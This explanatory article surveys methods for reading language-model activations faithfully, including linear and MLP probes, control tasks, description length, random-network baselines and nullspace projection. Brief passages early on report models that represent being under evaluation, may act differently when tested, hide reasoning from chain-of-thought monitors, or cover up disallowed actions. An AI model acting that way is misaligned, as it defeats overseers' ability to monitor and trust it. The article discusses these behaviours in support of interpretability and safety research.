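# Reading a neural network's internal representations faithfully

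## What it means to read a network's internal state

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, whose results are lists of numbers called activations. Reading a network's internal state means translating those numbers into a claim in human terms, for instance that the network has identified a singular noun as the subject of a sentence, or that it has classified a conversation as a safety test. Any procedure that does this is a readout. A readout is faithful when its claim matches the representation the network itself uses, and when neither the reader nor the act of reading has added anything. This work belongs to interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. The field exists because people specify how models learn but not what they learn, as the survey *Understanding AI from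 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

An easier option for language models is to read their written reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of intended misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended doing so but warned that the opportunity may be fragile. Later evidence supports the warning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term project of fully reverse-engineering networks and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models may now do more of their computation without writing it out. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written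 reasoning, and OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent.

Tools for reading a network's activations are urgently needed, but they may not be ready. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which investigating agents with these tools were no better at predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions than agents with only transcripts. It therefore matters what a readout establishes, and explaining that requires some terms.

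### Vectors, layers and directions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the fragment "The man with the children" as an example. A language model should continue it with "is" rather than "are", because the subject, "man", is singular, even though the nearest noun is plural.

Models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. The software first splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If hₖ is the stream after layer k, then

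hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h′ₖ is the stream once the attention module has made its addition. Attention moves information between positions. The other module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies facts or transforms what is already there. In the example, the model predicts the next word from the vector at "children", the last position, so some attention step has to bring over the information that "man" is singular. And because each layer only adds, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written since, if one sets aside the normalisation steps that rescale the stream along the way.

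After the last layer, the software normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The logit for "is" minus the logit for "are" measures how probable "is" is relative to "are". It equals the dot product of the normalised vector with the "is" row minus the "are" row. If the model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%, the difference between the logits is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. At even odds it is zero. At the end of the network, "singular verb rather than plural" is therefore a direction in the space of activations, and how far the normalised vector extends along that direction determines the odds.

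Whether the same holds in the middle of the network is an empirical question. Under the linear representation hypothesis, it does. A concept corresponds to a direction φ, the dot product of φ with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting φ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weaker version, in which some concepts work this way. Simple linear readers succeed across many models and concepts, and adding a single direction can change what a model does. They also list a fair number of counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

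The directions are hard to find for two reasons. First, nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the 400th number, for example, to stand for anything by itself. Second, networks may store many more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an idea known as superposition. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, but if it is right, a direction that picks up one concept will also pick up faint traces of others. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but even then, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has identified.

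### The copy is exact, so the errors come from elsewhere

Reading a neural network's activations mostly avoids a problem with measuring a living brain, where the instrument can affect the tissue. Activations are stored in computer memory, so software can copy them without changing the run.

One can check that a saved copy of a network's internal state is complete by recomputing the output from it. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers language models prefer when several would be equally valid, did this at the end of the network, where only normalisation and the output matrix remain after the last MLP. It recomputed the model's preference for 7 over 5 from saved vectors and compared the result with the logits measured in the actual runs. The two agreed to within about 0.00001 on a logarithmic scale where a 99-to-1 preference is 4.6, so the rounding error is too small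 to affect conclusions about what the model represents.

Distortion most often comes from the method used to read the activations. A probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations, can learn to work out the answer for itself. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model that has chosen one path in a small symbolic world also represents the paths it did not choose. In the first test, a probe on the activations had a paired accuracy of 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that saw only the text and the choice. A follow-up found a flaw in the design. A probe that can tell which candidate the model chose can sometimes deduce the unchosen target by elimination, so it could have scored well even if the model did not represent the unchosen path at all.

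Sion fixed the design by using matched pairs of worlds. Within each pair, the correct answer changed, but the model's choice stayed the same and the candidates' vectors were bit-for-bit identical. A decoder given only the choice and those vectors must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. Accuracy under these conditions was 0.521, statistically indistinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18).

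Methods that describe a network's internal state in sentences have more room to add content than methods that pick a label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in words. They state that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on. Even so, a fluent description may reflect both the activation and what the describing model already assigns high probability, and the sentence alone does not show how much comes from each.

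A different kind of error arises when a researcher changes activations instead of only copying them. To learn whether an activation matters, the researcher has to alter it, and the altered activation may be one the network would never have produced. Harding gives an example with the running sentence. A researcher edits an activation to erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the model loses its preference for the singular verb, as predicted. But the edit has also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, and that could explain the result equally well. Asking the model a question is an intervention too. In a standard left-to-right transformer, a question placed after the fragment leaves the activations at "children" unchanged, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. But the answer comes from activations at new positions, which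 exist only because the question was added.

The last of the three sources of error is the network's own goals, meaning outcomes that training has made its behaviour tend towards. These can mislead even when the reader and the copy have no faults. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the activations indicated that the model represented itself as being under evaluation, though its text never mentioned it. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, an accurate readout made during the test can still be a poor guide to the model in ordinary use. Self-reports are even more vulnerable, because a model's answer to a question about its own state is itself an output, and training may have affected it in the same way as the model's other outputs. Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions, so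 this possibility is not far-fetched.

### Decodable, used, correctly named

People who report that a network "represents" something may be making any of three claims, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

Information is decodable if some method can recover it from the activations. At the last position of "The man with the children", a probe could almost certainly recover that "children" is plural, because that is the word at that position. This doesn't show whether the plural affects the model's choice of verb, and it should not if the model handles agreement correctly. Information is used when later layers read it, so that changing it changes the output. A model that reliably chooses the right verb must use the number of "man" in this sense.

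Researchers can mislabel information even when they have shown that the network uses it. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that tracks whether the verb should be singular, shows that altering it flips the verb, and labels it "number of the subject". It might really be "number of the first noun". In "The man with the children", the first noun is also the subject, so no experiment on that fragment can distinguish the two labels. In "Beside the man, the children", the first noun is singular and the subject is plural, so the labels predict different verbs. Researchers can test a label on inputs like this, but only against the alternatives they think of. The evidence for a label therefore always depends on the list of alternatives, which arguably makes naming the least secure of the three claims.

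Sion points out that a failed detection is evidence about the particular instrument and cases tested. Despite the score of 0.521, the model may have represented the unchosen path in a form that this decoder could not detect.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have debated for decades when an inner state counts as a representation. Harding turned conditions that many of them accept into tests for language models. Machine learning researchers often use "representation" to mean simply an activation, but Harding uses it in a stronger sense, in which saying that a system represents a property helps explain how well or badly it performs a task. Harding's three criteria are that the activations carry information about the property, that the system uses that information to perform the task, and that an activation can misrepresent the property.

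The information criterion has a tidy mathematical form. Write Z for the property and h for the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can never fall below H(Z | h) in expectation. A probe with low error on fresh data therefore guarantees that at least a certain amount of information is present. The guarantee runs in one direction only, because a bad probe may simply be a bad probe.

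To test whether a system uses information about Z, Harding asks for an intervention that makes the activation less informative about Z while leaving the information about every other property roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information. An example that Harding credits to an anonymous referee shows why the change must be the expected one. Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If erasing number moves both to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output has changed a great deal but still favors a singular verb just as strongly, so the intervention has affected something other than number.

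The third criterion, misrepresentation, has a practical use in explaining a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher could test this by editing the activation so that it indicates a noun, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether BERT now finds the sentence more acceptable. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word.

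A faithful readout of that original activation would have to report "verb", because the network represents the word as a verb even though it is a noun in the sentence. But researchers normally train probes on correct labels, which teaches the probe to answer "noun". A probe that gives the correct label when the network is wrong may be drawing on information the network has but does not use. In such cases, high accuracy can be evidence that the probe is not a faithful readout.

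*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general and so less explanatory. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing in part that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a limited domain. These objections have some force against a general theory of representation, although Harding offers the criteria as building blocks, not as a definition. They have less force against the criteria as a standard for readouts. Any experiment uses a particular set of inputs, and without the idea of misrepresentation we can't tell whether a readout correctly describes the network's state or only matches the facts about the world.

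Harding raises a more serious difficulty. Both interventions require the researcher to know how the later layers extract the property from the activation, and nobody does. The arithmetic in those layers is completely known, but no part of it is labelled "number" or "part of speech". Harding proposes using probes in place of the later layers, restricting them to plausible candidates (for instance, linear probes no larger than necessary), and requiring an intervention to work on all of them. In practice, researchers train several probes and hope they are a fair sample. Support for a claim about representation is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends heavily on whether a probe extracts the property in anything like the way the network does.

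## Classifiers trained on hidden activations

The most common way to find out whether a network's activations contain particular information is to train a probe to extract it. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers recovered many kinds of information from language models, including parts of speech and sentence length. People soon began to disagree about what these results mean, and they still do.

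### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activation at the last word of "The man with the children" contains the number of the subject. The researcher runs the network on many such fragments, saves the activation h at the last word from one chosen layer, and labels each activation 1 for a singular subject or 0 for a plural one. The network's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then fits

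y = g(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This is a linear probe, which can only separate the classes with a flat boundary. A multilayer probe, or MLP probe, puts one or more hidden layers in between, as in y = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can draw much more complicated boundaries. The last step is to test the probe on fragments that played no part in the fitting.

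Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. With two classes, W reduces to a single vector w, and b can stay at zero. Training starts at w = (0, 0), where every fragment gets a 50% probability of being singular. For each training fragment, gradient descent adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w, where y is now the correct label and p is the probe's current probability. If the first fragment is singular with h = (1.0, 0.5), and the multiple is 1, then w becomes (0.5, 0.25) and the probability for that fragment rises from 50% to 65%. Suppose that after many such steps w settles at (2, −1). The researcher then tries four new fragments:

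| Fragment | h | Score 2h₁ − h₂ | Probability of singular | Correct label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | (1.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 88% | singular | 0.18 |
| The dogs near the gate | (−0.5, 1.0) | −2.0 | 12% | plural | 0.18 |
| The letter from the lawyers | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.0 | 73% | singular | 0.45 |
| The girls beside the car | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 62% | plural | 1.41 |

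The probe gets three out of four right. The last column is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and it averages 0.56 bits. Singular and plural are equally common here, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If the average stayed the same over a large sample, the activations would carry at least 0.44 bits of information about the subject's number.

### What a good score can hide

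A classifier may score well even if the layers under study contribute nothing, because the words alone may reveal the answer. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to classify emotions from a language model's activations. The best one, at layer 11, reached 63.6%, where guessing would give 10%. But the same kind of probe reached 54.5% on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, and a classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no neural network, reached 54.6%. The processing up to layer 11 therefore added about nine percentage points.

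The other possibility is that the probe learns to find the subject and determine its number, even though the network never does. A large probe with plenty of training data can do this if the activation preserves enough of the sentence. The probe's accuracy then reflects its own ability to learn grammar.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so every "cat" might be labelled an adverb and every "quickly" a plural noun, whatever the context. Because the labels are random, a language model doesn't learn them in training, and a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

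The labels need to stay fixed. Shuffling them among the examples is an easier check, but it leaves no rule that could carry over to new data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a parity task with a baseline of 0.5, while the real probes were almost perfect. This kind of result rules out leaks between training and test data but reveals little about the probe's capacity, since even an enormous probe would score at baseline.

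Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their unrestricted MLPs had 1,000 units per hidden layer.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
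| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger ones are far more accurate on random tags, so their accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task and removes much of the memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help; the one-layer MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. On a harder task, predicting which word each word attaches to grammatically, that MLP was slightly more accurate on random behaviour (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

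Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to access in the first layer, which would give the probe a small advantage that has little to do with grammar.

But that explanation exposes a weakness in the method, because control accuracy was supposed to measure the probe alone, yet it changes with the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a probe based on prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite. The paper traced the problem to the assumption that a representation can't help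 with random labels, which is false if the representation makes words easy to tell apart.

A control also has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a successful answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by inferring an activation's position in the chain. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their average lead in AUROC was 0.284 in the Llama model tested (3.1 8B) and slightly smaller, 0.263, in the Qwen one (2.5 7B). AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *Excess Separability* (2026),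 which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, has to compare two different sets of test items. As controls, it requires both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets.

A high-capacity probe can make hidden activations seem to add information when they don't. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) generated labels from a model's outputs alone and tested whether hidden activations seemed to add anything. In one setting, the simplest comparison showed a gain in 286 of 600 runs with MLP probes and in none of 600 with linear probes. A more careful test reduced the MLP count to 13.

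### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that restricting probes is a mistake. If the goal is to measure how much information the activations R carry about a property T, the right quantity is the mutual information I(T; R), the same measure that Harding's information criterion uses. The expected cross-entropy of a probe q exceeds the remaining uncertainty H(T | R) by a definite amount:

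H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + the average of KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true distribution of the property given the activation and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from it. Any inadequacy in the probe therefore makes the activations look less informative than they are. The probe that predicts best on fresh data gives the tightest estimate, however large it is. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer, because the probe could not have learned the task if the information weren't there.

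They also made a more damaging argument based on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information to it. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, so the two contain the same amount of information. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. The same would be true of a network with random weights, as long as it also produced different activations for different sentences.

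Pimentel and colleagues suggested measuring instead how much a word's context adds. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages, and used the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText reduced it to 0.39, a difference of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, but on grammatical relations between words it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%.

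The estimated part-of-speech gain was slightly negative in six languages. In theory, the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations contain the word's identity and more. The estimates can fall below zero because actual probes learn from limited data and perform worse than an ideal probe. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this. They also agreed that BERT might make grammar easier to extract even if it adds no information, and they called on the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

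The claims about mutual information are correct, but it is the wrong quantity for a faithful readout. A network's later layers have limited computing power, so they can use information only if it is in a suitable form, which mutual information does not measure. The objection that control tasks punish memorisation has a similar limitation. Memorising words may well be part of linguistic competence, but if the probe does the memorising, the result is not evidence about the network.

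### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, developed a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives 99% probability takes only about 0.015 bits to send, while a label at 50% takes a full bit. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also needs bits to convey it. The total number of bits is the description length, which is short only if a simple rule connects the activations to the labels.

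One way to charge for the probe is to send the labels in instalments. Alice sends the first block, t₁ labels out of K possible classes, with no help from any probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total each time. A pattern that the probe learns from a few examples saves bits on almost the entire dataset. They also tried directly counting the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. This count is the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights after training and an agreed prior, so weights that need little precision add few bits.

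They applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment. On ELMo's initial word vectors, an ordinary probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, measured with the method that encodes the probe's weights directly, was 267 kilobits for random tags and only 163 for real ones. At ELMo's first layer the gap was much wider, at 470 kilobits against 85. This method also prunes unnecessary units, and at that layer it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. Across ten probe designs tested on the initial word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for real tags in all ten.

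Description length mostly removes the need to search for a probe of the right size. However, it still measures how hard information is for a particular kind of learner to extract, and different information may be easy for the network's later layers to use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the dependence on the reader explicit. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is then the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve:

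H_V(Y | X) = the minimum over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]

Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information, and the argument for using the most powerful probe holds. If V contains only linear predictors, usable information is what an ideal linear probe would measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as its plain text in Shannon's sense but far less usable information for any reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and so can a layer of a neural network. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't apply, and it makes sense again to ask what a layer contributes.

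The argument about probe size then becomes a question of which V to choose. For a faithful readout, V should match what the network's later layers can do with the activation, but as Harding pointed out, nobody knows how those layers extract a given property. A modest alternative is to try several probe sizes and check whether the conclusion stays the same. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well a decoder can reconstruct the input to a layer of an image network from that layer's output. Where the layer was a real bottleneck, larger decoders kept doing better, so no single score was final. But in 18 of 20 cases, the linear decoder and the largest one gave the same result on whether the trained layer beat a random one, so comparisons may be more trustworthy than absolute scores.

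### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right family of probes from first principles. A model's final scores are Λh, where h is the last activation and Λ is the output matrix. Replacing h with Mh and Λ with ΛM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every output unchanged, so the coordinates of h are partly arbitrary. Conversely, Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, the final activations of any two models with identical output scores differ only by an affine transformation, which is an invertible matrix plus a constant shift if the output layer has offsets.

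A finding about what a network represents shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a probe family contains a probe for one set of coordinates, it also contains an equivalent probe for any other. They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as being a finite-dimensional linear space of functions. The only families that satisfy both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

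The standard case where degree 2 matters is a property that holds when two binary features are equal. In a synthetic test with both features embedded in 64 dimensions, linear probes scored 0.501, which is chance, and quadratic probes scored 1.000. Lee and Kondor found a similar contrast for subject-verb agreement in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Agreement depends on whether the two words have the same number, which is a product of two features. A probe that added linear scores for the two words had an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, and one that could multiply them reached 0.901 to 0.955.

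The theorem explains why linear probes are a natural choice and not just a convenient one. But Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final layer and leave open what holds in the middle layers, where most probing takes place. The symmetry alone also doesn't exclude MLP probes of fixed width, since their first layer of weights can adapt to any affine change of coordinates. The theorem excludes them because its definition of "shallow" requires the sum of two probes to belong to the same class, and the sum of two such MLPs may need a wider one.

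A quadratic probe can perform a comparison that the network never made. If a network stores a and b separately and never checks whether they match, the probe will still detect whether they do with perfect accuracy. The match is decodable at degree 2, but the probe does the multiplication. It seems safer to treat "decodable at degree 1" and "decodable at degree 2" as separate findings and to report which one was obtained.

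### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another way to separate the network's contribution from the probe's is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it ran a huge number of statistical tests without correcting for that number. The paper lists several popular AI interpretability methods that similarly produce plausible findings on networks with random weights.

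For probes, it proposes a formal test. Train a probe on the real network and record its score, then do the same on B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. When the paper applied this test to BERT and the sentiment of film reviews, probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but the trained network did not do significantly better than the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it did significantly better only at the middle layers.

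A probe can beat chance on a network with random weights because the network still gives different words different vectors, and the probe can learn that the vector for "dreadful" tends to come with negative reviews. Beating chance is therefore a very weak test of what a network represents. The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The experiment used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage over the random one grew towards the later layers.

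A comparison with random weights can show different things depending on which weights are random. The paper also revisited a well-known finding that a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. This time it kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the end of the network, random layers had reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers had improved on it slightly, leaving a clear difference between the two. The model therefore does have something like a map, but most of it is in the word vectors. Randomising those as well would instead have shown how much of the map comes from training at all.

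Voita and Titov made a similar comparison with ELMo, again keeping the trained word vectors, and found that description length distinguished trained networks from random ones better than accuracy did. For parts of speech at the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with trained layers and 95.7% with random ones, while the description lengths were 209 and 273 kilobits. But for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer needed slightly more kilobits than the random one (56.8 against 54.3) when the total explicitly included the classifier's weights, though fewer when the labels were sent in batches.

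### Predicting activations from labels

All of these probes predict a property from activations, and their scores for different properties aren't comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a speech model, and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, using the best layer for each task. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the higher score doesn't show that the speaker's identity matters more in the model.

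Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the activation from a full set of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the word and its grammatical role. Its error is the share of the activation's variance left unexplained, 1 − R². The researchers then remove one group of features, refit the probe and see how much the error rises. If the error rose from 40% to 43% without the speaker and from 40% to 55% without the speech sounds, the variance explained only by the speech sounds would be five times that explained only by the speaker.

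This also helps separate features that tend to occur together. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so an ordinary probe may identify the word and infer the grammar from it. If grammatical labels still improve the prediction of the activation once the word is in the regression, they account for something that word identity does not. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical and lexical features each contributed independently, and that how much the speaker mattered depended strongly on what the model had been trained to do. These results depend on which features the researchers included, since an omitted feature may be responsible for an effect attributed to an included one.

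Neuroscientists have long used both decoders and encoders. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), a decoder tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, ignoring all their other variation, while an encoder measures how much of the activations' variation the feature explains. The encoder's measure is a useful guide to importance only if important features produce a lot of variation.

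Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show that this can be badly wrong. They discuss a small network trained to compute two features of a string of binary inputs, one easy (a linear function of the inputs) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It computed both without error on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, although the network reads both out in the same way.

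The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, and a mixture of these spreads the signal thinly across many dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, found similar biases when one feature was more common in the training data, and across a range of models and training methods.

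The bias can also make comparisons between networks misleading. Lampinen and colleagues found that the representations of a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those of a network trained only on the easy one, and very different from those of a network trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on hard features could even look less like each other than like networks that had learned something easier. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way could carry out an ordinary computation while its internal states looked like noise.

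An ordinary linear probe would have done better on the network with two features. The network's output layer is linear and recovers both features without error, so a linear probe could too, whereas an encoding probe would score the easy feature about ten times higher than the other. But the linear probe would work just as well on a feature that the output layer doesn't use. To distinguish the features a network uses from those that are merely present, researchers have to change the activations, for example by removing a feature and checking whether the output gets worse.

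## Testing whether decoded information is used by removing it

When a probe finds a property in a network's activations, that does not show that the network computed the property because its task required it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes would find a property that was useless for the task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

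For one typical network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 82.9% of the time for the same kind of network trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still almost the same for both kinds of training data.

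In a simpler experiment, networks had to check whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" far more often than chance, though less reliably in smaller networks. Training apparently does little to remove information a network doesn't need, as long as the network has the capacity to hold it.

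### Subtracting a direction

The simplest way to remove a property from an activation is to delete the direction that a probe has found for it. A linear probe with weights w scores an activation h by the dot product w · h. To bring that score to zero, one subtracts the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The network then continues its computation from h′ instead of h.

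The invented probe for subject number in the previous section had w = (2, −1). For "The key to the cabinets", with h = (1.5, 1.0), the score is 2 and w · w is 5, so the edit subtracts 0.4 × (2, −1). This leaves (0.7, 1.4), and the new score is 2 × 0.7 − 1.4 = 0. The table shows this edit and another, discussed below, for all four fragments.

| Fragment | Subject | h | After deleting (2, −1) | After deleting (5, 1) |
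|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | singular | (1.5, 1.0) | (0.7, 1.4) | (−0.13, 0.67) |
| The letter from the lawyers | singular | (1.0, 1.0) | (0.6, 1.2) | (−0.15, 0.77) |
| The dogs near the gate | plural | (−0.5, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.6) | (−0.21, 1.06) |
| The girls beside the car | plural | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.6) | (−0.08, 0.38) |

The old probe now gives every fragment a score of zero, but the subject's number is still easy to find. The singular fragments have first coordinates of 0.7 and 0.6, and the plural ones both have 0.3. A new probe could classify all four correctly, which the original probe did not.

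Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by training a new probe on the edited activations, deleting that probe's direction too, and repeating until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, the second round deletes the direction (1, 2) and moves every fragment to (0, 0), which erases the number along with everything else the activations encoded.

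### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They deleted a linguistic property from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so accuracy was about 94% before the deletion.

"Amnesic Probing" includes two controls. The first deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions, to show how much damage any deletion of that size would do. The second restores the correct labels for the deleted property as extra inputs and retrains the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

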